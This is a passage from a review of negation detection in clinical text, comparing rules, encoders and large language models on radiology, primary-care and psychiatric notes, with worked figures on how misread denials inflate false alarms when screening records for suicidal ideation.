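van Aken and colleagues attributed about 45 percent of the best model's errors to inconsistent labels. Annotators had marked findings after "consistent with" as present in some notes and possible in others, for example. Another 20 percent involved a cue far from the finding, as in "His rash on the right hand was examined further and is now resolved." Lists caused 8 percent. Misspelled cues such as "probalbe" caused 5 percent, a surprising weakness in a model that reads words in pieces.

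### Rules and trained models on Dutch records

van Es, Reteig and colleagues (2022), in *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts*, compared three methods on the same 12,419 medical terms, of which 1,748 were negated. The first used a Dutch translation of ConText's rules. The second was a biLSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. The third was RobBERT, a Dutch encoder model. The researchers split the records into ten parts and tested the two trained models on each part after training them on the other nine. These are the F1 scores, in percent.

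| Type of record | Rules | biLSTM | RobBERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General practitioners' entries | 73.2 | 88.9 | 93.1 |
| Specialists' letters | 82.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 |
| Radiology reports | 93.2 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Discharge letters | 90.6 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| All | 85.7 | 91.3 | 94.4 |

The rules nearly matched the biLSTM on radiology reports, which have a fairly regular style. They did worst on general practitioners' entries, the least structured of the four record types. In total, they wrongly marked 331 terms as negated, compared with 85 for RobBERT. Most of these false alarms occurred because the rules extended a negation too far or used a cue that applied to a neighboring word. Their list of words that end a negation lacked the Dutch word "wel" (roughly "but" in this context), and adding it would have prevented 18 of the false alarms.

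RobBERT missed about 110 negated terms, and the rules missed about 190. Dutch clinicians put a minus sign after a symptom to show its absence, as in "pale-", and this notation accounted for 23 of RobBERT's misses and 51 of the rules'. Adding the minus sign to the list of cues would help with these but cause new errors, because the same character serves as a hyphen. The rules would then mark "infection" as negated in "infection-induced disease". Uncertain phrasing and annotators' mistakes explained many of RobBERT's other errors. Combining the three methods by vote gave an F1 of 93.6 percent, slightly worse than RobBERT alone.

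van Es and colleagues estimate that RobBERT is close to the highest score possible on this collection, given how often the annotators disagreed. But the trained models always learned from the collection they were tested on, while the rules came mostly from translated English lists. The comparison supports using an encoder where labeled local notes exist. It doesn't show how well RobBERT would do at a hospital without them.

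### Negated side effects in tweets

Negation can also cause errors in classifiers built for other tasks. Drug safety researchers search social media for reports of side effects, and a program that can't recognize negation will count "no pain" as a report of pain.

In *NADE*, Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues (2021) trained three encoder models to mark side effects in tweets. Nearly all the training tweets either reported a side effect or mentioned none, so hardly any denied one. The test set had 468 tweets, including 73 real ones that negated a side effect, such as "No pain no inflammation" after an injection. Any side effect a model marked in those 73 was a false positive.

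The researchers tried two repairs. One used NegEx to discard side effects within the scope of a negation. The other added 253 negated tweets to the training data. Volunteers had written these by altering real tweets. For example, they changed "got me going crazy" to "didn't get me going crazy". The table shows the number of false positives in the 73 tweets, averaged over five runs. A model could mark several phrases in one tweet.

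| Model | No repair | NegEx filter | Negated examples | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 73.4 | 24.4 | 23.2 | 13.6 |
| PubMedBERT | 67.4 | 23.8 | 19.0 | 12.6 |
| SpanBERT | 100.8 | 38.6 | 65.2 | 27.6 |

Training on negated examples cut false positives by about 70 percent in two models and 35 percent in the third. Adding 100 ordinary tweets without side effects made no difference, so the improvement came from the negated examples and not from the extra data. The models had apparently learned to treat any mention of a side effect as a report that someone had it, because their original training data contained almost no counterexamples.

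Both repairs also made the models miss more real side effects. With the NegEx filter, BERT's recall fell from 65.6 to 58.0 percent, partly because people describe some side effects with a negation, as in "I cannot sleep anymore". With the negated examples, recall fell only to 63.9 percent, and precision rose by about 9 points. Using both repairs removed the most false positives in the negated tweets but gave a lower F1 than the negated examples alone. *Increasing Adverse Drug Events extraction robustness on social media*, a follow-up by Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues (2022), also tested speculation about side effects. Their repairs reduced false positives by 60 percent for negation and 80 percent for speculation.

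A suicide classifier could fail in the same way if its training notes mentioned suicidal thoughts mainly when patients had them. One precaution is to train it on many notes in which patients deny such thoughts, preferably real notes, since the volunteers' tweets differed from the originals by only a few words.

### Errors after a move to Texas

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *MedError* that negation still causes trouble when software moves between hospitals. They ran four existing programs from the Mayo Clinic and the University of Kentucky on 4,237 annotated notes from three Texas health systems. Two of the programs used rules and two used transformers, the family of models that includes encoders. The programs looked for signs of delirium, falls, patients' ability to manage daily activities, and social problems such as food insecurity.

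The researchers sorted 1,187 distinct errors (707 false positives and 480 missed findings) into 25 classes. The three most frequent were implied inference (the note only hints at the finding), negation, and exclusion (the program should have ignored the text, such as advice to patients). Negation errors were common in the notes on cognition and on social problems, where smoking was one of the findings most affected.

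Liu and colleagues used large language models only to sort these errors into classes after other programs had made them. The best model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 of just 50.5 percent with the full set of classes. The study doesn't report what share of all negated findings the programs got wrong, so negation could be a frequent cause of errors even if the programs handled most negations correctly. The ranking is approximate because the human reviewers agreed on only 60 to 68 percent of the classes before they settled their differences.

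### Tools still in use

Rules remain popular because they are quick, need no labeled notes, and let a user see why a finding got its label. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) describes ConText as widely adopted in clinical software and says there is no clear evidence that trained programs outperform it. The Dutch comparison is evidence that they do, at least when trained on similar notes. It ran its rules through medspaCy, a free package that includes ConText.

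NegEx is still used, mostly as part of larger systems. Argüello-González, Aquino-Esperanza and colleagues combined a customized version with a neural network for Spanish records (*Negation recognition in clinical natural language processing*, 2023). Sahoo and colleagues based their 2026 search filter on NegEx phrases.

The case for NegBio is weaker. The radiology study *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* found that NegBio and NegBERT, an encoder trained for negation, did not generalize well enough to use without adapting them to local reports. It also warns that NegEx and NegBio read each sentence separately, so neither could connect "Denies SI, plan or intent" in the invented note with the overdose two sentences earlier.

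## Large language models tested on annotated notes

A large language model (LLM) given ten worked examples in its prompt can distinguish present findings from absent ones in radiology reports almost as well as an encoder trained on thousands of reports from the same hospitals. Results on other medical text range from excellent to very poor. Some of that variation comes from small or outdated models, but much of it comes from differences in the studies' tasks and definitions of an error.

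### Radiology reports in Taiwan

A hospital group in Taiwan uses software that highlights alarming words, such as "pneumothorax", "fracture" and "tumor", in radiology reports or sends them to a doctor's pager. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, published in October 2026, tested how well encoders and LLMs could prevent alerts about findings the radiologist had ruled out.

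The researchers used 6,000 reports in English from three hospital branches: 4,200 for training, 600 for deciding when to stop training and 1,200 for testing. Annotators labeled the reports word by word. Two of them labeled the same 1,000 reports independently, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.957. However, the scores cover only 12 alert words, which appeared 2,385 times in the test reports. Nearly half of these mentions (1,160) were negated.

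The encoders labeled every word directly, while the LLMs had to delete the negated passages and return the rest of the report unchanged. For example, given "No pneumothorax. Rib fracture.", a model should return only "Rib fracture." A program then aligned the answer with the original report and checked which alert words were missing. It ignored words the LLM had added, so invented text did not lower a model's score.

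Each LLM received ten example reports, chosen to cover different kinds of negation. In the table, "symbols" covers short forms such as "(–) Metastasis" and form fields such as "Dense MCA sign: No". All figures are percentages, calculated with negated mentions as the positive class.

| Model | F1 | Recall, negation in sentences | Recall, negation by symbols |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, human labels | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.8 |
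| Bio_ClinicalBERT, human labels | 98.4 | 99.3 | 96.8 |
| ALBERT, human labels | 98.2 | 99.2 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 97.4 | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.7 | 97.4 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.7 |
| ALBERT, labels from GPT-5.3 Chat | 97.2 | 98.9 | 93.7 |
| BERT, labels from GPT-5.3 Chat | 94.9 | 99.0 | 66.1 |

Encoders trained on 1,260 or more human-labeled reports outscored GPT-5.3 Chat by an average of only 0.9 points, with a margin of error that reached down to zero. Encoders trained on 840 reports or fewer were not clearly better or worse than any of the three LLMs. A hospital would therefore probably have to label about a thousand reports to gain accuracy by using an encoder instead of an LLM.

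The comparison among the LLMs is a little unfair, because a radiologist had refined the instructions by testing them on GPT-5.3 Chat. Adapting the instructions to the other two models raised F1 from 83.6 to 85.8 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus but lowered it from 87.8 to 85.8 percent for Gemma 4, on about 80 practice reports and without examples. The encoders also had an advantage because they were trained on data from the same hospitals they were tested on, and trained programs often lose accuracy at other hospitals.

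F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Judging from the published scores, GPT-5.3 Chat left in about 17 of the 1,160 negated alert words, each of which would cause a needless alert. It also deleted about 44 words that it should have kept. These deletions are more dangerous, because the doctor would get no alert about a finding that the radiologist had reported or suspected. For the best encoder, the estimates are about 11 words wrongly left in and 24 wrongly deleted.

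### A labeling rule designed for alerts

The annotators used only two labels. One covered findings that are or may be present, so "R/O pneumonia" (rule out pneumonia) and an infarct that "cannot be excluded" should both trigger an alert. The other covered negated findings and some kinds of speculation.

That speculation came in two forms. In some reports the radiologist saw no sign of a problem but suggested another scan to be sure, as in "No CT evidence of acute infarct. Suggest MRI to exclude hyperacute infarct". In others the radiologist couldn't judge the finding, for instance because the patient had moved during the scan.

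The rule makes sense for alerts, since none of these cases warrants paging a doctor. But it gives the same label to findings the radiologist looked for and didn't see as to findings the radiologist couldn't assess. Applied to psychiatric notes, it would treat "Denies SI" (suicidal ideation) and "Unable to assess SI, patient sedated" as the same. A clinician who read the second as a "no" could send a suicidal patient home.

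Only nine of the alert words in the test reports involved this kind of speculation, too few to show how well the models handle it. None of the alert words was negated by a prefix, as in "nontumoral", so the scores also don't measure how well the models handle words like "afebrile".

### Letting an LLM label the training data

To save experts' time, the researchers also had each LLM label the 4,200 training reports and trained new encoders on those labels. These encoders scored an average of 4.2 points below the ones trained on human labels when the training sets were small, and 2.2 points below when they were large.

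The choice of LLM for labeling made little difference to how well the encoders performed. GPT-5.3 Chat was the most accurate of the three LLMs, but encoders trained on its labels were not reliably better than those trained on labels from Gemma 4 or Qwen3.6-Plus.

Negations written with symbols caused the largest losses. BERT found 96.8 percent of them after training on human labels but only 66.1 percent after training on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat, which found 97.2 percent. An encoder can evidently develop a weakness that the LLM that labeled its training data doesn't have. The researchers examined 29 alert words that ALBERT had classified correctly after training on human labels but not after training on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat. The LLM had made the same mistake on 13 of them and classified the other 16 correctly. On those 16, ALBERT wrongly removed 11 findings and missed five negations,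 four of them written with symbols.

LLM-made labels are nonetheless very cheap. The researchers estimate that an expert would need 63 to 126 hours to label the training reports, while GPT-5.3 Chat could do it for about $77, plus 6 to 12 hours of an expert's time to write the instructions. On these estimates, the LLM is cheaper if the expert earns more than $1.50 an hour. Human labels raised the final F1 by between half a point (ALBERT) and 3.6 points (BERT).

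Running an LLM on every report costs much more than running an encoder. GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and $21.80 to process the 1,200 test reports, while ALBERT took 57 seconds and one cent. At those rates, a million reports would cost about $18,000 with the LLM and less than $10 with the encoder. The difference would matter to a hospital with an archive of millions of reports, though a clinic checking a few hundred could ignore it.

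### Instructions and examples

The wording of the instructions used to matter a lot. *Evaluation of General Large Language Models in Contextually Assessing Semantic Concepts* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested three OpenAI models on 150 intensive-care notes. A program had already picked out 2,288 medical terms, and the models had to classify each one as negated or not. The study compared three kinds of prompt: a plain question, a question that described two situations that count as negation, and a series of smaller questions that allowed for uncertain cases. The F1 scores below, in percent, are for terms on which two clinicians had agreed.

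| Model | Plain question | Question with two situations | Series of questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 | 19.2 | 39.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 81.0 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 90.8 |

Describing the two situations raised text-davinci-003's score by 15 points but lowered GPT-3.5's to 11 percent, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4's score varied much less with the wording on these terms. On terms where the clinicians had disagreed and reviewers settled the label, it still ranged from 63.6 to 80.5 percent.

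These scores aren't directly comparable with other scores for absent findings. The annotators had to decide whether earlier treatment meant a condition should be negated, so a cured infection could count as negated, although most schemes would label it historical. The F1 scores also appear to be averages over the "yes" and "no" answers, since the published sensitivity equals the accuracy for every model and prompt.

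*BRIDGE* covers 95 models and 87 tasks, including the 2010 i2b2 task on assertion status. Adding five randomly chosen examples to the instructions raised the overall score of 91 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5 out of 100, the highest score of any model, and the small Llama 3.2 1B rose from 12.7 to 24.4. Telling the models to reason step by step improved only 11 of them, and only slightly.

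The overall score combines very different tasks, including summarizing records and assigning billing codes, so it doesn't show how much examples help with negation. Part of the gain probably comes from showing the model what an answer should look like. Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026) planned a test without examples for *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* but dropped it because the models' answers often didn't follow the required format.

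In BRIDGE, most LLMs with additional medical training scored below related general models when tested without examples. Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical, for instance, scored 33.4, compared with 39.1 for the general Llama 3.1 70B.

### A small model on German emergency notes

An LLM did far worse than a trained encoder at a hospital in Stuttgart. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* (Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues, 2025) compared three models for extracting symptoms from emergency department notes. All three could run on the hospital's own servers, so patient data would not have to leave the hospital. BioGottBERT is a German encoder, which the researchers trained on local notes. GLiNER is a smaller model that looks for whatever categories a user names. Mistral-Nemo is an LLM with 12 billion parameters, released in 2024. The table shows how well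 each model marked negations, in percent.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BioGottBERT, trained on local notes | 78 | 90 | 84 |
| GLiNER | 56 | 25 | 35 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 60 | 16 | 25 |

Mistral-Nemo missed 84 percent of the negations, and even the trained encoder missed one in ten. The pipeline discards a symptom only if it detects the negation, so with Mistral-Nemo it would usually have recorded "no dyspnea" as dyspnea (shortness of breath).

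The result is weaker evidence about negation than it seems, because Mistral-Nemo missed most items of every kind. It found only 35 percent of the symptoms and 14 percent of the body parts. Under the prompt, it had to find all three kinds of item in a whole note, explain each choice and return a list, which is much harder than judging a term that someone has already marked. The researchers also checked the models on only about 22 notes, 15 percent of the 150 they had annotated.

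One small model and one prompt are too little evidence for Diaz Ochoa and colleagues' broad conclusion that LLMs are "very limited" in biomedicine. They expect a larger Mistral model to do better. Their practical case for the encoder is stronger, because about 130 annotated notes were enough to train it and it ran on the hospital's own computers.

### A negation at the end of a list

Yoshihara and colleagues had more success with a locally run LLM. They extracted symptoms, vaccinations and dates of onset from Japanese primary care notes about patients with fever or a suspected infection. On 151 test notes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, reached an F1 of 87.5 percent with 18 examples. The open model Gemma 2 27B reached 86.3 percent with the same examples. After further training on 500 notes, Gemma reached 90.6 percent, but its lead over Claude was within the margin of error. Search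 patterns written by physicians reached 68.5 percent.

The researchers found that many of the LLM's mistakes involved a list followed by a single negation, which they call collective negation. One example is "Diarrhea, nausea negative." The patient may have neither symptom, or may have diarrhea without nausea. Another is "Abdominal pain and vomiting. Wheezing negative." The patient may have only the first two symptoms, or none of the three. The period after "vomiting" doesn't show which meaning is intended, because some clinicians use periods and commas interchangeably in lists.

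The same form would be risky in a psychiatric note. "SI, plan, intent negative" could mean that the patient denies all three, or that she has suicidal thoughts and a plan but no intent, depending on whether "negative" covers the whole list or only the last item. "Denies SI, plan or intent" is much clearer because the cue comes first and "or" ties the items together.

Yoshihara and colleagues did not count these errors and point out that even experts would struggle to agree on the right reading. A better model can't recover information that the writer left out. It could report that the phrase is ambiguous, but the instructions were to skip any item that was missing from the note or that the model was unsure about, so the output was the same in both cases. Training on notes from the same clinics may help, since a model can learn that a certain physician always puts "negative" at the end of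 a list of absent symptoms.

### "No" and "no evidence" in treatment guidelines

*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about treatment guidelines. GPT-4o had turned passages from 289 guideline documents into 10,456 questions, each with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on "no" answers was 31.6 percent. This looks like strong evidence that LLMs misread negation, but GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the test did not use patient records.

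One question was whether dry needling (inserting thin needles into muscles) adds anything to physical therapy for chronic neck pain. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes", although according to the guideline dry needling "provides no added benefit". Wang and Chen attribute such errors to difficulty with negative statements, especially double negatives.

The 31.6 percent is weak evidence about how the model reads. According to the paper's description of the method, the model received only the question in the basic test, so it apparently never saw the sentence it is supposed to have misread. Its low score may instead reflect having to answer from memory, since it also did poorly on "yes" questions, with 60 percent right. In a separate test on systematic reviews (summaries of all the studies on a question), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3 to 91.6 percent when it could read the abstract from which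 the question came.

The model answered "no evidence" to 751 of the 1,450 questions whose correct answer was "no", and "yes" to only 241. It more often mistook a treatment that studies had found ineffective for one that nobody had studied properly than for one that works. People make this mistake too. The human reviewers who checked the review questions disagreed largely because of how one of them separated "no" from "no evidence". The equivalent error in a patient's record is to confuse a symptom the patient denied with one the record doesn't mention.

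### What a score per phrase can hide

The studies behind the main results differ in almost everything that affects a score. The dates given are those of the studies, and some of the models are much older.

| Study | Text | Model and date | Unit scored | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* | Radiology reports, Taiwan | GPT-5.3 Chat, October 2026 | Mention of an alert word | F1 97.4 |
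| Yoshihara and colleagues | Primary care notes, Japan | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, September 2026 | Symptom or other item in a note | F1 87.5 |
| Wang and Chen | Treatment guidelines, US | GPT-4o-mini, March 2026 | Question with the answer "no" | Accuracy 31.6 |
| Diaz Ochoa and colleagues | Emergency notes, Germany | Mistral-Nemo 12B, November 2025 | Negation marked in the text | F1 25 |
| Liu and colleagues | Intensive-care notes, US | GPT-4, January 2024 | Medical term already found | F1 94.4 |

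Even a model with the highest of these scores could make errors in many notes. Suppose a model labels 97 percent of findings correctly and a typical note mentions 20 findings. If the errors were spread at random, only about 54 percent of the notes would have no errors.

Errors cluster, which makes a single average score harder to interpret. Misjudging the scope of one negation can reverse the meaning of every item in a list. A model that misreads a form field such as "Suicidal behavior: none" may repeat the mistake for every patient whose clinician used that form. If the test set contains few notes with that form, the mistake will barely affect the score.

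On the Taiwanese reports, for example, Gemma 4 missed almost one in five negations written with symbols or as form fields, but these made up only 15 percent of the negated alert words, so its overall recall was still about 95 percent. If they had made up half, as they easily could in psychiatric notes that rely heavily on forms, its recall would have been about 89 percent. A hospital should therefore check a model's recall separately for each way its clinicians write negations, and add extra examples of the rare ones to the test.

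Scoring whole documents hides other distinctions. In *Multicriteria Optimization of Language Models for Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction*, Mata, Pachón and colleagues (2025) trained encoders to decide whether sections of Spanish medical records mention one type of heart failure. Their label for absence covers sections that rule out heart failure, describe another type, don't specify the type, or never mention heart failure. An encoder could do well on this task without distinguishing a diagnosis that is ruled out from one that is never mentioned.

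The best encoder's published F1 was 98.5 percent, but this seems to be an average over both labels, and more than 90 percent of the test documents were negative. For the documents that mentioned the condition, the F1 was about 92 percent, calculated from the published counts of 37 false alarms and 9 missed cases among 275 positive documents.

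## Studies of suicidal ideation in patient records

In routine care, far more notes record that a patient denied suicidal ideation than that a patient reported it, so a program that misreads even a small share of denials can flag mostly patients who denied it. Many published studies report good scores, but several tested programs on psychiatric or emergency records in which about half the cases were positive. Hardly any of the studies report how often a program misread a denial as suicidal ideation.

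Researchers search clinical notes for suicidal ideation because diagnostic codes, which hospitals assign mainly for billing, miss most of it. *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that codes capture only about 3 percent of suicidal ideation and 19 percent of suicide attempts.

### Eighty denials for each affirmation

The largest count comes from OM1, a health data company. Palmon, Momen and colleagues (2021), in *Use of a Natural Language Processing-Based Approach to Extract Suicide Ideation*, searched more than 3.8 million American notes from patients whose records mentioned suicide at least once. Their program found 2,088,144 notes that negated suicidal ideation, such as "patient denies thoughts of suicide", and 25,255 that affirmed it, or 1.2 percent of the two groups combined. The remaining 1.7 million or so did neither clearly, for instance because they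 contained only a family history or the warning text from a medication label.

Suppose another program reads the 2.1 million notes with a clear answer and finds 95 percent of the affirmations, or 23,992. Its precision then depends almost entirely on how many denials it misreads:

| Share of denials misread (%) | False alarms | Precision (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 104,407 | 19 |
| 1 | 20,881 | 53 |
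| 0.1 | 2,088 | 92 |

Even if a program misread only one denial in a hundred, almost half of the notes it flagged would be denials. Finding every affirmation would raise its precision only from 53 to 55 percent. To reach 90 percent, it could misread no more than about one denial in 780.

OM1's counts also come from a program, so they contain errors. The program's precision was 83 percent for affirmations and 93 percent for negations, and its recall was about 70 percent for both. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true share of affirmations is about 1.1 percent, which hardly changes the calculation. The program would also have misclassified only about 0.2 percent of denials, perhaps because experts had approved the phrases it searched for. But Palmon and colleagues call the figures preliminary, and their conference poster doesn't explain how they chose the test notes. If affirmations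 were more common in the test notes than in the full collection, the program's precision for affirmations would be lower in the full collection.

No academic group seems to have published a comparable count of notes, but one has counted patients. Bejan, Ripperger and colleagues (2022), in *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing*, searched over 200 million notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 187,047 patients whose notes contained phrases about suicidal thoughts. The software classed at least one mention as affirmed for only 50.1 percent of these patients.

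The figures of half and 1.2 percent are compatible because one counts patients and the other counts notes. A patient who reported suicidal thoughts once and denied them at 80 later visits counts as affirmed in the Vanderbilt figure but adds 80 denials to a count of notes. Software errors also raise the patient figure. If a program misreads 5 percent of denials as affirmations, a patient with 14 denials has about an even chance of at least one false affirmation.

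For phrases about suicide attempts, 95.0 percent of the patients had an affirmed mention. Clinicians routinely ask about suicidal thoughts and record denials, whereas a phrase such as "tried to take her own life" is rarely negated. Negation is therefore a much bigger problem when searching for suicidal thoughts than for attempts, at least with these search phrases.

### "Suicidal behavior: denied"

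One style of form caused many of the errors in a study of pregnant women in Boston. Zhong, Karlson and colleagues (2018), in *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records*, sampled 5,282 women who had no diagnostic code for suicidal behavior, which in this study includes suicidal thoughts. Of these women, 1,120 had notes from pregnancy or the six weeks afterward that mentioned suicide.

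The researchers ran these notes through cTAKES, a widely used clinical text program. They flagged a woman if at least a quarter of the mentions in her notes were affirmed, current and about herself, which gave 486 women. One researcher then read the charts of 100 of these women and confirmed suicidal behavior in 30, a precision of 30 percent.

Most of the false positives came from cTAKES mislabeling mentions, mainly by missing negations. Clinicians in these hospitals often recorded the answer in a form field, as in "suicidal behavior: none" or "suicidal behavior: denied". cTAKES relied on NegEx, which did not recognize a negation after a colon, so cTAKES marked these fields as affirmed. The fields also had no closing punctuation, so cTAKES could in principle have applied "denied" to whatever the next field named, though Zhong and colleagues don't report this.

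The one-quarter rule was meant to tolerate occasional errors, but it does little to protect against an error repeated at every visit. Suppose a woman has 12 appointments, and each note contains both the form field and the sentence "Denies SI". If the program misreads only the form fields, it counts half of her 24 mentions as affirmed and flags her, even though she denied suicidal ideation at every visit.

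Zhong and colleagues list four other common errors:

- The program treated a suicide attempt in 1996 as current.
- It attributed a father's threats of suicide to the patient.
- It read the section heading "Hx of Suicidal Behavior" (history of suicidal behavior) as a finding.
- It counted suicidal thoughts that a drug might cause in future.

The invented note about the woman who took an overdose contains a form field and mentions a past attempt, a relative's suicide and a warning about the future, so it could cause most of these errors at once.

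The rarity of suicidal behavior only partly explains the low precision. The researcher found one case of suicidal behavior among 100 women the program had not flagged. If that rate held for all the unflagged women, the program caught about 146 of the 152 real cases among the 1,120 women but also flagged about 340 of the other 968, or 35 percent. These figures are rough because another sample of 100 charts could easily have contained no cases or four.

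Diagnostic codes were more precise. Chart review confirmed the codes for 76 percent of a sample of women who had them. But the codes had missed all of the estimated 146 women the program found, and the researchers had searched the notes of only about 2 percent of the women without codes.

Form headings were also a problem in *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database*, a study of London records, which reports a disproportionately high number of headings and neutral mentions, such as "Suicide attempts/ideation", during classifier training. A developer can easily add a rule for a particular form, but has to see the form first.

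### Rules that follow the grammar

Two years before the Boston study, Gkotsis and colleagues built a program for mentions of suicide. It divides a sentence into a tree of nested phrases, looks for a negation term, and uses rules on the tree to determine whether the term applies to the word beginning with "suicid". In "Denies feeling low but has suicidal thoughts", the tree should put the denial and the thoughts in separate phrases joined by "but". The rules can then establish that the denial doesn't apply to the thoughts, even though only a few words separate them.

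The program classified 91.9 percent of the test sentences correctly. It found 94.6 percent of the affirmed mentions but mislabeled about one in ten negated mentions as affirmed. These false positives had little effect on precision in the test because nearly half of the mentions were affirmed. At the same error rates, precision would be about 10 percent on OM1's notes, where affirmed mentions are much rarer.

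That estimate could be too pessimistic. OM1's notes come from many kinds of clinic, and their denials may be more formulaic than those in psychiatric records and therefore easier to interpret. However, a formulaic denial such as "Suicidal behavior: denied" is not a full sentence, which a parse tree requires.

### Training a classifier on rule-made labels

To avoid labeling notes by hand, Cusick and colleagues in 2021 used rules based on NegEx to label notes for current suicidal ideation, then trained a neural network on those labels, a method called weak supervision. According to *Identifying suicide documentation in clinical notes through zero-shot learning*, the network had 81 percent precision and 83 percent recall.

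A network can learn to avoid repeating scattered mistakes in its training labels because they don't form a pattern, but it is less likely to avoid a mistake that the rules make every time. If the rules labeled every "Suicidal behavior: denied" as affirmed, the network would be trained on many consistent examples of the wrong answer. Researchers can now have an LLM label the notes instead, but in the Taiwanese radiology study, encoders trained on such labels could still do badly on negations written with symbols.

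### Why negation hardly mattered at the top of a ranking

Bejan and colleagues ranked patients by how strongly their records matched a list of phrases about suicide. They joined all of a patient's notes into one long document and gave each phrase a weight:

> weight = (times the phrase appears in the patient's notes) × log(N / n)

In the ranking formula, N is the number of patients in the hospital's records and n is the number whose notes contain the phrase, so rare phrases count for more. The formula ignores negation, but reviewers still confirmed 197 of the 200 highest-ranked patients for suicidal ideation (98.5 percent) and 193 of 200 for suicide attempts (96.5 percent).

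The researchers then removed patients whose records contained only negated mentions. This did not change the top 200 for suicidal ideation. It removed one false positive from the list for suicide attempts, which raised precision to 97.0 percent.

The filter probably made so little difference for two reasons. First, patients reach the top of the list when clinicians write about suicide often and in specific terms, such as "wanting to end his life", and few people with records like that have never been suicidal. Second, the reviewers counted a patient as a case if the notes contained any evidence of suicidal intent at any time, even if ten years of denials followed.

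The method works much less well further down the list. The researchers estimated that, even with the negation filter and diagnostic codes added, precision would fall below 90 percent after the first 1,321 patients, or 0.7 percent of those retrieved. A few hundred clear cases may be enough for a genetic study, but a hospital that wants to find everyone at risk would have to search further down the list, where negation matters.

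Across the whole list, the filter raised average precision for suicidal ideation from 55.2 to 57.5 percent. This increase is a poor measure of the true benefit, because the researchers had checked only a small share of the patients and their system estimated the status of most others from their position in the same ranking.

### Llama 2 on a psychiatric ward in Dresden

Wiest, Verhees and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models*, tested three versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on 100 admission notes. One was the standard English model, and the other two, Emgerman and Sauerkraut, had further training in German. All three ran on a hospital computer, so the notes did not have to leave the hospital.

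Two psychiatrists had agreed on whether each patient was suicidal, counting thoughts, plans and attempts up to the time of admission. Doctors on this ward describe suicidality in their own words. One may write that there is no reason to assume suicidal ideation, and another that suicidal intent is not clearly ruled out. Both phrases contain a negation, but the second leaves open the possibility that the patient is suicidal.

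The researchers first asked a plain yes-or-no question, then added one, two or three invented examples. In a final version, the model explained its view of the note and then answered yes or no based on that explanation. These are the main results the article gives in full, in percent.

| Model | Prompt | Recall (sensitivity) | Specificity |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Emgerman | Plain question | 42.6 | 89.8 |
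| Emgerman | Three examples | 83.0 | 91.8 |
| Emgerman | Step by step | 17.0 | 75.5 |
| English Llama 2 | Plain question | 85.1 | 63.0 |
| English Llama 2 | Step by step | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Sauerkraut | Plain question | 87.5 | 61.2 |
| Sauerkraut | Step by step | 81 | 77.6 |

The article's text gives the first specificity as 98.8 percent, probably a digit swap for 89.8 percent. Only 89.8 percent fits the 66.2 percent average of recall and specificity reported for the same prompt.

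With the plain question, Emgerman missed more than half of the suicidal patients, while the other two models wrongly flagged well over a third of the non-suicidal patients. Including three examples in the prompt almost doubled Emgerman's recall without adding false alarms, so a hospital that tested only the plain question would have underestimated the model.

Reasoning step by step cut Emgerman's recall to 17 percent. The model also raised more false alarms and did worse overall than a coin toss. Greater reluctance to answer "suicidal" would alone have reduced false alarms, so something probably went wrong between the explanation and the final answer. Step-by-step reasoning didn't harm every model: compared with the plain question, Sauerkraut gained more in specificity than it lost in recall. The harm also may not apply to newer models trained to reason.

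The best result is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the highest of 15 combinations of model and prompt tested on the same notes. Its precision also depends on the share of patients on the ward who were suicidal. The published percentages are consistent with about 47 suicidal patients and 49 others, which gives a precision of about 91 percent. At the same recall and specificity, precision would be about 11 percent on OM1's notes, where positive cases are much rarer.

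### Four encoders on notes from Houston

In *Suicide Phenotyping from Clinical Notes in Safety-Net Psychiatric Hospital*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained encoders on 500 evaluation notes from a public psychiatric hospital in Houston. Each note could have up to four labels: suicidal ideation, suicide attempt, exposure to someone else's suicide, and self-injury without intent to die.

The average F1 over the four labels was 70 percent for BERT, 72 for BioClinicalBERT, 74 for MentalBERT and 78 for RoBERTa. BioClinicalBERT was trained on hospital notes and MentalBERT on mental health forums on Reddit, but RoBERTa, a general model trained on more text, scored higher than both. A single RoBERTa model that assigned all four labels together scored 81 percent.

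RoBERTa's F1 for suicidal ideation was 86 percent, but 294 of the 500 notes had that label, so a program that flagged every note would score 74 percent. The F1 for exposure to suicide was only 5 percent, because just 22 notes had the label. A model like this would probably miss the mother's suicide in the invented note.

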